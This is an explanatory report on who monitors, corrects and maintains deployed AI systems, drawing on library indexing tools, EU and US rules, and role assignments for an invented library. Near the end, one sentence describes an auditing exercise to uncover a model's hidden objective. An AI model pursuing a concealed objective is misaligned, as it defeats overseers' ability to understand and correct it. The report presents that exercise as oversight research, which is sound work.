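# Looking after AI systems in use: who monitors, corrects and maintains them

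## What the upkeep of an AI system involves

An institution that adopts an AI system has to look after it for as long as it is in use. Someone has to check whether the outputs are still good enough, correct those that aren't, and update the system when the things it depends on change. *Custodianship* means this work of monitoring, correcting and maintaining an AI system after adoption, together with the responsibility for it. The institution that uses the system is the *adopter*, and the organisation that develops or sells it is the *supplier*. (The European Union's AI Act uses the terms "deployer" and "provider".) An institution can be both, for example when a library builds its own software.

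Most AI systems need upkeep even when their code stays the same. Machine learning derives a relation between inputs and outputs from past examples, and that relation becomes less reliable as new cases differ from those examples. A program that sorts titles into alphabetical order doesn't have this problem and will still sort them correctly in twenty years. Drawing on years of experience with live systems at Google, Sculley, Holt and colleagues found in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that machine learning systems are fairly quick and cheap to develop and launch, but difficult and expensive to maintain.

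### Two library systems and an invented one

Libraries have run AI systems long enough to have learned something about upkeep, mainly in subject indexing. An indexer describes what a publication is about using standard terms ("descriptors" or "headings") from a fixed list, called a controlled vocabulary, so that readers can find everything on a topic under one term.

Annif is an open-source toolkit for automatic subject indexing. The National Library of Finland built the first prototype in 2017, partly because commercial tools gave it little control and supported Finland's languages poorly (Schumann and Mergel, 2026, *AI-Supported Automated Subject Indexing and Metadata Management with Annif and Finto AI*). In May 2020 the library launched Finto AI, a web service built on Annif. A librarian pastes in a text such as a summary, receives suggested headings in Finnish, Swedish or English, and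 decides which to keep. At the University of Jyväskylä, students who submit a thesis get the suggestions first, and a librarian makes the final check. Three people look after Annif, with help from outside institutions that report bugs and contribute code.

EMa, short for the German word for "cataloguing machine", is the German National Library's system. The library stopped indexing digital publications by hand in 2010 and began assigning subject categories automatically in 2012, at first with bought-in proprietary software. *Automatic Subject Cataloguing at the German National Library* (Poley, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2025) describes EMa, which replaced that software in spring 2022 and has Annif at its core. Every day EMa collects newly arrived publications, extracts their text, runs the models and writes the results into the catalogue. No librarian approves each record first, which is the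 main practical difference from Finto AI. In 2023 EMa assigned subject categories to about 1.3 million digital publications. For finer indexing it uses a vocabulary of some 1.4 million descriptors. The library also runs a research project on newer methods, and *DNB-AI-Project at SemEval-2025 Task 5* (2025) reports the project's test of an ensemble of large language models on the same kind of task.

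The *example library* is an invented city library, used here to keep calculations simple. Its AI assistant answers 4,000 questions a week from the public. At adoption, 8% of its answers are wrong, or 320 a week. Each further percentage point adds 40 wrong answers a week, and most people who receive one will have no reason to suspect it.

### Five ways a system gets worse

A system can get worse without any fault in its code, most simply when its inputs change. In experiments with EMa's indexing models, Poley and colleagues found that a model gives more accurate results on the kind of text it was trained on, such as titles or tables of contents. A library that trains a model on titles and later feeds it full texts should therefore expect worse headings, even though the software hasn't changed. The example library would have the same problem if it tested its assistant on adults' questions and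 then opened it to schools.

AI systems also need upkeep because the world changes. EMa's trained models can suggest only descriptors that occurred in their training data, so a model trained in 2018 could never assign a heading for COVID-19. EMa partly gets round this with a second method, which matches words in the text against the whole vocabulary and needs no training examples, but is much less accurate on its own. According to *Content-Based Quality Estimation for Automatic Subject Indexing of Short Texts* (2018), both types of method lose considerable performance when the terms and relevant concepts in new texts differ from those in the training data. For the example library, the change could be as small as new Sunday opening hours that nobody added to the assistant's source documents.

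Rules and vocabularies change when people decide to revise them. *Reading the Neighborhood* (2026) describes how a board of indexing experts at ZBW, a German economics library, updates the library's thesaurus of about 6,000 descriptors every year, so a heading that was right last year may now be obsolete. It is less clear how quickly such changes cause problems. For *Temporal Concept Drift and Alignment* (2022), researchers automatically indexed 180 files of encyclopedia text with the US Library of Congress headings of 1910. Of the 1,478 resulting terms, 107 (7.24%) no longer existed in that form in a related vocabulary of 2020. That is a modest loss for 110 years, but the count leaves out new headings, which a model trained on the old list would fail to assign.

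A supplier can replace the model that a service runs on. Suppose the example library told its assistant to send legal questions to the reference desk, and the old model did so. After the supplier switches to a newer model, which may well be better on average, the assistant starts to answer legal questions itself. Sculley and colleagues explain that even an improvement can do damage, because a system built on a component has often adapted to that component's errors, and a silent update that removes the errors disrupts the parts that were adjusted to them. A later section covers how adopters can use contracts and testing to deal with such updates.

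Finally, people change how they use the system. One of the Finnish librarians whom Schumann and Mergel interviewed worried most about "hidden mistakes", wrong headings that look plausible, and thought inexperienced users would have the most trouble spotting them. If a library has beginners check suggestions instead of experienced indexers, or if the experienced ones get used to clicking "accept", more wrong headings reach the catalogue even though the suggestions are as accurate as before. If the library later trains a new model on those records, the old model's errors become examples of correct indexing. Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop, in which a model influences its own future training data.

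The usual technical term for much of this is *drift*, a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can make a system less accurate. Strictly, drift doesn't include a supplier swapping the model, which changes the system while the questions and their correct answers stay the same. It also doesn't include cases where staff stop checking, which may not affect accuracy at all. An institution that watches only for drift in this sense would miss both problems.

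AI systems also don't always get worse in use. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) examined a risk algorithm that the US Veterans Health Administration uses nationally, and found relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019. The study treated the period around the pandemic separately, as one of sudden drift, and warned that gradual drift might be greater in places with more varied patients or faster-changing care. The Finnish interviewees said that Annif, which was under steady development, had become more accurate over the years and made fewer obvious mistakes. An adopter therefore has to measure its own system's performance to know whether it is getting worse.

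### Precision, recall and F1

For the example library's assistant, the share of wrong answers is a sensible measure. Indexing needs something more, because a system can fail in two directions: it can suggest headings that don't belong, and it can miss headings that do. *Precision* is the share of suggested headings that are correct. *Recall* is the share of correct headings that the system suggested. The *F1 score* combines them:

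F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an expert has given a book four headings, and the system suggests five, three of which match the expert's. Precision is 3/5 = 0.60, recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and F1 is 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 = 0.67. If the system instead suggests only one heading, and it is correct, precision rises to 1.00 but recall drops to 0.25. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.63, but F1 is only 0.40 because it is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower value. A system therefore can't get a high F1 by suggesting only the headings it is surest of, or by suggesting everything.

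Real scores look low to a newcomer. In a test on 10,682 German-language digital publications, EMa's combined models reached a precision of 0.455, a recall of 0.612 and an F1 of 0.474. The F1 is lower than the 0.52 that the formula gives for that precision and recall because Poley and colleagues calculated each measure for every publication separately and then averaged the results. The average of many F1 scores generally differs from the F1 of the averages, so two institutions comparing F1 scores need to know which method each used. All three measures also count only the expert's headings as correct, although a heading the expert didn't choose may still be useful to a reader.

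### Monitoring, correction and maintenance

To detect change, an adopter compares later measurements of an AI system's quality with the *baseline*, the quality it measured at adoption. To make the comparison fair, it can keep a *reference set*, a fixed collection of inputs with answers agreed by experts, and run the system on it repeatedly. It also needs a *reviewer*, a person with subject knowledge who judges outputs from live use. The *system owner* is the named person in the adopting institution who is responsible for one AI system and may pause it.

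Custodianship consists of three kinds of work. Monitoring is finding out how the system is doing. Correction is dealing with a particular fault, including the wrong outputs that have already gone out. Maintenance is the regular work that falls due whether or not anyone has found a fault. Suppose reviewers monitoring the example library's assistant find that 12% of its answers are now wrong, which is 480 a week, up from 320 at the start. The system owner corrects the fault by tracing the extra errors to an outdated page about fines and having it rewritten. If the errors were serious, the owner might also switch the assistant off and rely on the *fallback*, the way staff deliver the service without it, perhaps by telephone and at the desk. Maintenance includes adding questions about new services to the reference set every spring.

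At the German National Library, monitoring, correction and maintenance are linked. Indexing experts judge samples of EMa's descriptors and add the ones it missed. The corrected samples join the training data, and several times a year the library introduces newly trained models that use the current vocabulary. Poley and colleagues write that automatic cataloguing is "not a one-off, completed process". A dedicated unit has done this upkeep since 2014.

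Correction seems to be the neglected part of upkeep, at least in medicine. In *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) observe that existing methods mostly use statistics to detect deviations and focus less on understanding and repairing them. They argue that one likely result is that an institution switches a system off without trying to fix it, disrupting the work that depends on it.

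### Where the idea comes from

In 1974 the computer scientists Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady began to formulate what they called laws of software evolution. The first holds that a program embedded in some human activity becomes steadily less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it. Lehman exempted programs that an exact specification fully defines, such as one that solves a chess puzzle. In 1992 Ward Cunningham added the metaphor of technical debt, in which a shortcut is a loan and the later upkeep is the interest.

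Sculley and colleagues applied the metaphor of technical debt to machine learning. They argued that machine learning systems have all the upkeep problems of ordinary code, plus new ones that come from data. Because a model mixes its inputs together, changing one input can alter the effect of all the others, so a developer can rarely repair one part in isolation. By then, engineers had developed "DevOps", which builds automated testing and monitoring into software delivery. "MLOps" did something similar for machine learning, and *The Deployment Wall* (2026) attributes its emergence to the discovery that data, integration and operations cause more trouble in practice than modelling does. AI agents, which plan and act through other software, make upkeep harder still. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (2026) points out that their variable outputs can trigger actions in outside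 systems, whereas earlier models mostly delivered a prediction.

This engineering tradition covers tools well but gives less guidance on who in a hospital or library should monitor the systems. In medicine, *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technologies* (Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte, 2020) addressed that question. It proposed that health systems set up "algorithmic stewardship" programmes, modelled on the committees that oversee a hospital's use of antibiotics. These programmes would work to ensure that AI is safe, effective and fair in use for all of a hospital's patients.

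Peter Embí, a physician and specialist in medical informatics, took a different model, pharmacovigilance, in which regulators, manufacturers and doctors monitor a drug after its approval. In a 2021 commentary Embí argued for "algorithmovigilance", a word his institute had already used as the title of a news item about a conference panel, the Regenstrief Institute's *Algorithmovigilance* (2019). Embí (2024) defines it as the scientific methods and activities for "evaluation, monitoring, understanding, and prevention of adverse effects of algorithms in health care". Embí named one limit of the comparison with drugs in the Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021), which is that an algorithm's performance also depends on how an institution deploys it and who works with it. Later writers have widened the term accordingly. *Compliance-by-Design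 in an AI-Enabled Platform for Early Crohn Disease Interception* extends it to user behaviour, complaints and effects on workflow, and advises writing the monitoring plan before the system goes live.

### What NIST found in 2026

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, surveys the whole field. The team started from 23 papers and drafted monitoring categories, with some help from three language models that sorted the abstracts. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 experts from US federal agencies, one with 26 from universities, companies and civil society, and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These figures add up to 216, although the document also gives a total of more than 250.) Two reviewers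 sorted the participants' statements into categories, revising the categories as they went, while the reading list grew to 87 papers.

The result is six categories of monitoring, which overlap somewhat. The library questions in the table are illustrations.

| Category | What it measures | A question for a library |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does the assistant still get at least 92% of the reference set right? |
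| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently across its infrastructure | Did all of yesterday's new publications get their headings? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact, and the quality and transparency of what people get | Do indexers still read the suggestions before they accept them? |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse | Can a user get the assistant to reveal someone else's loans? |
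| Compliance | Whether the system meets laws, standards and guidelines | Does the library delete chat logs when its privacy rules require it? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide downstream effects on people | Have books in minority languages become harder to find? |

Human factors took up a larger share of what workshop participants said than of the literature, while security took up a smaller share. Rao and colleagues think this could mean that research has neglected human factors. The evidence is suggestive at best, since the participants were not a random sample and the organisers worked from notes, without recordings.

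Their main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent". Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, how often, who should do it, and what should happen once somebody notices an anomaly. Several asked for performance baselines and for thresholds that would trigger a review. The survey collects expert opinion and published work, mostly about generative AI, and didn't test whether any monitoring method works. A library has no accepted standard to adopt, so it has to choose its own measures and decide how much decline it will tolerate. It also has to search for advice under several names, because useful research on the same problem may appear under "MLOps", "algorithmovigilance" or a label that doesn't mention AI.

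## Deciding who is responsible

Legislators have decided who must monitor some AI systems, mainly those that can seriously affect people's rights or safety. Most AI systems used in libraries are not among them, so a library usually has to divide up the work itself. It can still borrow from the official rules, which describe in some detail what suppliers and adopters should each do.

### The EU AI Act

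The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Annex III lists sensitive uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

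Article 72 makes the supplier of a high-risk system responsible for monitoring it throughout its life. The supplier has to write a monitoring plan, collect data on how the system performs, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 73 also requires the supplier to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The supplier normally has to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, but within 10 days if somebody has died and within 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure.

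Adopters have their own duties under Article 26. They have to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system in operation, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An adopter that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities. Much of the data that a supplier needs for its own monitoring can only come from adopters.

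Most of these duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets start dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. These dates apply to both the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the adopter's duties in Article 26. A system already in use by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Suppliers and adopters must bring systems intended for public authorities into line by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

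The start date for Articles 72 and 73 is less clear. They are in a different chapter, which the postponement doesn't affect. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026, still holds for provisions without their own date. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, accordingly lists both articles as applicable since then to suppliers of certain Annex I systems. But the rules that make a system high-risk don't apply yet, so it's hard to see which systems a supplier would have to monitor. The European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, which will include a template, is due only by 2 September 2027, which suggests legislators expected monitoring to begin in earnest that December.

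Most library tools fall outside the high-risk rules. Annex III doesn't list subject indexing, catalogue search, reading recommendations or answering questions about opening hours. A library would come under the rules if it used AI to rank job applicants, as would a university library that used AI to watch for cheating in exams. Because the classification depends on the use, a library that screened applicants with an ordinary chatbot could also take on the supplier's duties under Article 25.

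Two lighter duties do apply to ordinary systems. Suppliers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Suppliers and adopters must also take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. Before the 2026 amendments, they had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate, which the European Union came to see as too burdensome, particularly for small organisations.

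### US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set the rules for US federal agencies. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies. The memorandum, known to officials as M-25-21, applies to the executive branch, which includes the National Library of Medicine but not the Library of Congress or any city library.

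The strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The consultancy ML Strategies (2025) lists decisions about civil rights, privacy, education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and health among the examples. A system can be high-impact even if a human makes the final decision. Before using such a system, an agency must test it, assess its likely impact and train its operators. It must then monitor the system, keep it under human oversight, and collect feedback from users and the public. People harmed by a decision should have access to human review and a chance to appeal. If a use doesn't meet these requirements, the agency must stop it safely.

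M-25-21 is unusually specific about who is responsible. Each agency has a chief AI officer, who sets up the monitoring process and keeps a central record of high-impact uses. Larger agencies also have a governance board, chaired by the deputy head, with staff from IT, budget, law, privacy and civil rights. Someone who took no part in developing a system reviews its impact assessment, and a named official then signs to accept the risk. Vought encourages agencies to choose an official who is already responsible for the service's results. In a library, that would suggest choosing the head of reference, who knows what a good answer is, rather than the head of IT.

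The chief AI officer can waive requirements for a particular system, but has to justify the waiver in writing, renew it every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and normally publish a summary. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a Department of Homeland Security directive, which took effect in September 2026, lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that the directive does not provide for independent review, notice to Congress or the public, or an expiry date.

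Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or end the use. The news site FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done, and its article *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* names the Labor Department, NASA and four others as having met the requirements. Some agencies had work left to do, a few appear to have missed the deadline, and others had reclassified their uses. Reclassification may be proper, but it's also the easiest way to comply. In August the government's personnel office advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants likely falls outside the category that needs closer risk management, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Under the EU's Annex III, the same use would usually count as high-risk.

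No later memorandum appears to have replaced M-25-21. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) adds requirements for large language models. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies so that contracts require compliance with those principles, and to give staff a way to report outputs that violate them.

### Guidance for libraries

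*Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*, from the American Library Association (ALA), offers advice to libraries that need to make their own rules, but has no legal force. It bases its recommendations on a set of values (public good, intellectual freedom, privacy, sustainability, equity and access, labour). According to the guidance, a library may reasonably decide to delay, refuse or remove a system, for instance because it doesn't have the staff to control the risks. The guidance also recommends that users be able to get help from a human and have a contact for questions or concerns about AI.

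The ALA's central recommendation on responsibility is that each library define what "meaningful human review" is for its own workflows. The definition should specify who reviews AI output, what training and subject knowledge they need, when they review it, and what authority they have to question, correct or reject what they find, or to escalate it to someone with more power to act. The ALA also wants libraries to train staff to document errors. The section after next discusses how far staff can rely on such reviews.

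The guidance is stricter for cataloguing. AI may draft descriptions or propose terms, but staff with the relevant expertise should keep the final say over metadata, especially for subject headings, local history, sensitive topics and material in non-Latin scripts. Staff should have "full control to accept, edit, or reject suggestions". Finto AI already works this way. The German National Library's EMa would have trouble meeting this standard because staff don't check each record.

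It isn't obvious that people should have to check every publication EMa categorises. At one minute each, checking the 1.3 million digital publications it categorised in 2023 would take about 21,700 hours, or a year's full-time work for 13 or 14 people, and a minute is very little time to judge what a publication is about. Poley and colleagues point out that without automation some kinds of publication, such as journal articles, would get no subject indexing at all. The ALA allows sampling "where appropriate" and procedures that depend on the scale and risk of the work. A library handling as many publications as EMa does would have to rely heavily on those allowances.

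The guidance also treats staffing as part of safety. It opposes using AI to justify job cuts or unpaid review work, and asks for paid time for staff to learn how the systems work. This is partly a professional association protecting its members, but there is also a practical argument. If a library dismisses its cataloguers because the software is good enough, it loses the people who could notice a later decline in quality.

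The guidance is less specific about who should do this work. It addresses most of its recommendations to "libraries" or "library workers", so each library still has to assign the tasks to particular people.

### The people an institution needs

The system owner decides what to do about faults, and needs the power to pause the system without asking anyone and the authority to assign other people to help. When nobody has this role, everyone who notices a problem can assume that somebody else is dealing with it. Having an owner who can't act is nearly as bad. Suppose the example library's assistant is giving 480 wrong answers a week, and only a committee that meets every four weeks may switch it off. As many as 1,920 wrong answers could go out before the committee meets. The owner also needs a deputy, because the system may fail while the owner is on holiday.

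Reviewers need access to the outputs they judge, time set aside for the work, and the authority that the ALA describes. Without reviewers, a library learns only of errors that users happen to recognise and report. An institution can easily create this role and then fail to staff it. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that an IT official at the US Agriculture Department considers human checking unsustainable after staff reductions.

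Technical maintainers keep the software running, do the tests and install updates. They need access to the logs and settings, and a contact at the supplier who responds. Without maintainers, reviewers will keep finding faults that nobody can fix. The maintainers may work for the library, the city's IT department or the supplier, but the owner should know which of them to call.

Privacy and security staff decide who may see what. Monitoring makes their job harder, because a reviewer can't judge an answer without reading the question, and library users ask about illnesses, debts and divorces. Rao and colleagues report that participants in the NIST workshops asked how to check logs while preserving privacy. Privacy and security staff should be able to forbid a use of data and to have the system stopped after a leak. Without such staff, a library may keep sensitive logs for years, or it may keep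 none and leave reviewers with nothing to check. The wording of their mandate also matters. FedScoop notes that Homeland Security's chief privacy officer formerly had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, and now only has to ensure that it complies with them.

A committee decides whether to adopt a system, how much decline the institution will tolerate, and whether to withdraw the system permanently. It needs control over money and at least one member with no stake in the project. Otherwise the people who championed a system also decide whether it has failed. M-25-21 has this weakness to some degree, since the chief AI officer is supposed to both promote AI in the agency and oversee compliance. A committee should also hear from the staff who work with the system, and the ALA suggests doing this through an advisory group or an existing staff body.

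Finally, the public needs a contact, a person or desk that takes complaints, arranges for a human to answer and reports the fault to the system owner. The owner must be required to reply to the contact, or complaints will pile up in an inbox. Without a contact, even a user who knows an answer was wrong has no easy way to tell the library.

One person can hold several of these roles in a small library. The ALA notes that many school librarians work without dedicated administrative support. For them, two people and someone they can call at the district office may cover all six roles. It's still sensible to have someone other than the owner judge at least some of the outputs.

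In the invented example library, the head of reference is the system owner, and the deputy head stands in. Two reference librarians are the reviewers, and a systems librarian does the technical maintenance. The city lends its data protection officer and IT security team. The committee consists of the library's deputy director, a branch librarian and the data protection officer. The enquiry desk is the public contact.

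| Task or event | Who does the work | Who decides | Who must be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a sample of live answers | Reviewers | Reviewers, on whether an answer is wrong | System owner |
| Running the reference set | Systems librarian | System owner, on whether the result needs action | Committee, if quality falls below its limit |
| Correcting an outdated source page | Staff of the service concerned | System owner | Reviewers, who check the new answers |
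| Complaint from the public | Enquiry desk | System owner | The person who complained |
| New model from the supplier | Systems librarian and reviewers test it | System owner | Enquiry desk |
| Personal data in an answer | IT security team | Data protection officer, who can order a pause | System owner, and the people affected where the law requires it |
| Pausing the assistant | Systems librarian | System owner or deputy, alone | Enquiry desk, committee, supplier |
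| Restarting it after a serious fault | Systems librarian | Committee, on the owner's advice | All staff who deal with the public |
| Withdrawing it for good | System owner | Committee | Public, staff, supplier |

The table gives each decision to one person or body, so that three people don't each wait for the other two to act. It also makes the assistant easier to pause than to restart. An unnecessary pause means a few busy days at the library's enquiry desk, while a late one lets the assistant send out hundreds of wrong answers that staff may never be able to trace. This reasoning holds only if staff can do the work without the assistant. A hospital whose staff can no longer do a task by hand would have to weigh the risks of pausing differently.

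### A specialist unit, a small team or a shared service

A permanent unit at the German National Library has looked after automatic cataloguing since 2014. It works with the IT department and now has about 30 people. Poley and colleagues list the expertise it needs: data management, machine learning, text mining, language processing, software engineering, hardware and specialised library knowledge. Few people have all of these, which is one reason the team needs to be fairly large. Another is that librarians don't approve EMa's results one by one, so the unit and the indexing experts who send it feedback are the main protection against bad headings.

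The National Library of Finland has no separate AI unit, only three people who look after Annif. Comparing them with the German unit's 30 overstates the difference, because the Finnish headcount leaves out librarians elsewhere who check Finto AI's suggestions as part of their ordinary work. The German unit also develops new methods and handles everything from collecting the texts to writing the records. Even so, a team of three is vulnerable, since one resignation removes a third of it.

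EMa is built around Annif, so a national library with a section of 30 people depends on software whose core team is three people in another country. Annif's code is open, so the German library could carry on with it if the Finnish team stopped. An adopter of a closed commercial product wouldn't normally have that option.

In a shared service, one institution runs the system and others use it. The University of Jyväskylä, for example, gets heading suggestions through Finto AI without training models or maintaining servers. For most libraries this is probably the only realistic way to get specialist maintenance, because 50 libraries can share the cost of a machine learning engineer that one library couldn't justify alone.

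Even when libraries share the technical work, each still needs its own system owner and reviewers. The central team can't know that one branch has closed for repairs, or that a local community objects to a heading. Test results for one purpose may also be of little use for another. FedScoop quotes Bowman making this point about Homeland Security, where one office may adopt a model that another office built and reviewed for a different mission. A member library also often has limited control. It can stop using the service but can't pause it for everyone, and it may not have access to the logs. The ALA advises libraries in that position to document the limitation and work with what they can see, such as outputs, user feedback and staff observations.

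There is no evidence that any of these arrangements catches more errors than the others, because the available accounts describe how each library organises the work but don't compare results. The choice depends mostly on volume and on whether a human sees each output. The example library gets 4,000 questions a week, which could hardly justify a unit of its own. Because no human checks its answers before they go out, it also can't rely on its staff to catch errors along the way, as the users of Finto AI can. It would do best to buy or share the technical maintenance and use its own staff time for reviewing.

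### Who should carry the main burden

People disagree about whether an institution that uses an AI system should do most of the work of looking after it. Participants in the NIST workshops asked "Who should do monitoring?" and "If anything is found, who can act on it?", and Rao and colleagues list responsibility among the field's open questions. The candidates are suppliers, adopters, governments and independent third parties. To do the job well, any of them would need data about the system, the skill to interpret the data, and a reason to look for problems.

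Suppliers are highly skilled and have much of the data. They employ the engineers, know when the model changes, and can compare thousands of customers. But they often don't know what their customers use the system for, or what a correct answer would be. A supplier could see that the example library's assistant replied in half a second and that nobody complained, without knowing that it gave the wrong Sunday hours. Suppliers' incentives are also doubtful. Workshop participants said that there was a lack of incentives to report incidents and that companies keep relevant information proprietary. Even if a supplier is willing to share logs, privacy law or its own promises to customers may limit what it can share.

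Adopters, by contrast, know the context and can recognise a wrong answer, but many lack AI expertise. One workshop participant warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". Adopters also see little of the model itself. A library has a good reason to monitor its system because it deals directly with the people it misinforms, but monitoring costs money and may show that buying the system was a mistake. Another participant asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there were so many compliance failures.

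The case for governments comes from Merlin Stein, Jamie Bernardi and Connor Dunlop, who set it out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024). They argue that to understand the effects of AI on society, someone has to connect information about how companies build models into products, how people use those products, and what incidents and other effects follow. These pieces lie with different organisations, which have little reason to publish them. Governments collect comparable information in other industries and could do so here. (Stein also reviewed a draft of the NIST survey, so the two works aren't entirely independent.)

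The argument is convincing for harms that no single institution can see. If a widely used indexing model gradually made books in minority languages harder to find, each library might notice only a few odd search results, while someone with data from 500 libraries could spot the pattern. The argument is much weaker for everyday quality, since no ministry will check a city library's answers about fines. Governments are also short of skilled staff. Rao and colleagues cite the view that many US agencies lack critical capacity to oversee algorithms. When governments use AI themselves, their incentives are no better than those of other users, as Homeland Security's waivers suggest.

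Independent third parties, such as auditors and university researchers, have the best incentive to monitor a system well, at least if the supplier doesn't choose and pay them, but they have trouble getting data. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to find out a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. Outside evaluations are also "often one-off events", in the words of a workshop participant, so they may miss a system getting worse over the following months.

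None of the four has the data, the skill and the incentive together, so making any one of them wholly responsible would leave a gap. The EU AI Act divides the work for high-risk systems in a way that fits their strengths fairly well. The adopter monitors the system in its own setting, the supplier analyses data from many adopters, and authorities receive reports of serious incidents. Where the law doesn't require this division, a library can adopt it by agreement. The library should judge the outputs itself, because nobody else knows the right answers, and expect the supplier to report changes and explain faults.

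However, a single library has little power to enforce such an agreement. The ALA admits that individual libraries can't put enough pressure on suppliers to hold them to account, and promises to negotiate with suppliers for the profession. Library associations and consortia might also take on some of the monitoring that Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop want from governments. They could pool error reports from their members, who have the subject knowledge to recognise a bad heading and would benefit directly from a better system.

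## Measuring the quality of outputs

Before a library judges its own system's live outputs, it has to define what counts as an error, collect test questions, measure a baseline, choose how much decline it will accept, and decide which records to keep. Reviewers can then judge random samples of those outputs. The library should define errors before it sees any results, because people who have seen a disappointing figure are likely to find reasons why some of the errors don't count.

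### What counts as an error

The example library could call an answer wrong if a person who acted on it would be misled about the library or its services. That still leaves borderline cases. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, an AI grader and human raters agreed on 88.3% of answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the AI rejected an answer that the humans accepted, for instance because the answer, though accurate, left out detail. A library has to decide whether incomplete answers count as wrong, and record the decision with examples.

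The definition of a correct descriptor can change the result a great deal. Poley and colleagues report an assessment in which subject experts rated the descriptors that an earlier combination of Annif models had assigned to 702 German-language digital publications. A descriptor had to match at least part of a publication's topic to count as useful at all. The experts rated 38% of the descriptors very useful, 30% useful, 22% slightly useful and 10% wrong. EMa's precision of 0.455 seems to imply that more than half its descriptors were wrong, because it counts only the original indexer's choices as correct. Although the two tests used different publications and models, much of the gap must come from the definition. The 10% also excludes descriptors the models missed, which the experts added separately.

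*Benchmarking Automatic Indexing Methods on German Scientific Literature* (Kähler, 2025) describes a compromise that gives partial credit. In the earlier example, the expert chose four headings for a book and the system suggested five, three of which matched. If a reviewer rates one of the two unmatched suggestions as half useful (0.5) and the other as useless (0), precision rises from 3/5 = 0.60 to 3.5/5 = 0.70, and recall from 3/4 = 0.75 to 3.5/4.5 = 0.78.

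Errors also differ in severity. The example library calls an error severe if someone could lose money, a legal right or their privacy because of it. An example is telling a borrower that the library has cancelled a fine when it hasn't. Sending someone to the wrong shelf is an ordinary error. The library counts the two types separately because the overall error rate could stay at 8% while severe errors became more common. Staff shouldn't base the list of severe errors only on mistakes they make themselves. Suominen, Inkinen and Lehtinen (2022), in *Annif and Finto AI*, observe that human indexers' mistakes are usually understandable, while those of algorithms often make no sense from a human perspective.

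### Building a reference set

A reference set should resemble the system's actual work. The National Library of Finland tests Annif on several collections, including theses, e-books, publishers' book descriptions, and questions and answers from the public libraries' "Ask a Librarian" service. The example library could take 300 past questions from its enquiry desk, remove the personal details, and have two reference librarians agree on the answers. It should add some questions that could lead to severe errors, because few would turn up by chance.

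Agreeing on the correct answers takes the most work. For one Finnish collection, four librarians independently indexed the same 50 newspaper articles. More often, institutions use existing catalogue records as the correct answers. Suominen and colleagues think such records are good enough for "ballpark estimates", but that other kinds of evaluation are also needed because indexing is open to many kinds of bias. Participants in the NIST workshops also named the lack of high-quality reference data as an obstacle to monitoring.

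The test items also have to be new to the system. Annif's best F1 scores, around 0.6 to 0.7, came from two Swedish-language collections in which the Finnish team had used some documents for both training and testing. The team considers those scores unrealistically good, and the other collections scored between 0.3 and 0.5. Poley and colleagues warn that reprints and parallel print and digital editions can cause the same problem unnoticed, when one version of a work is in the training data and another is in the test. A library that doesn't train its own models can still make this mistake if staff keep rewording the assistant's instructions until it passes all 300 questions. The score is then no longer a good indication of how the assistant will handle new questions. Keeping a third of the set hidden from those staff helps.

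Language models may also answer the same question differently on different days, so it's worth running each question several times. A reference set contains only the questions somebody thought to include, so a library also needs samples from live use to see how the model answers others.

### Why the baseline has to be local

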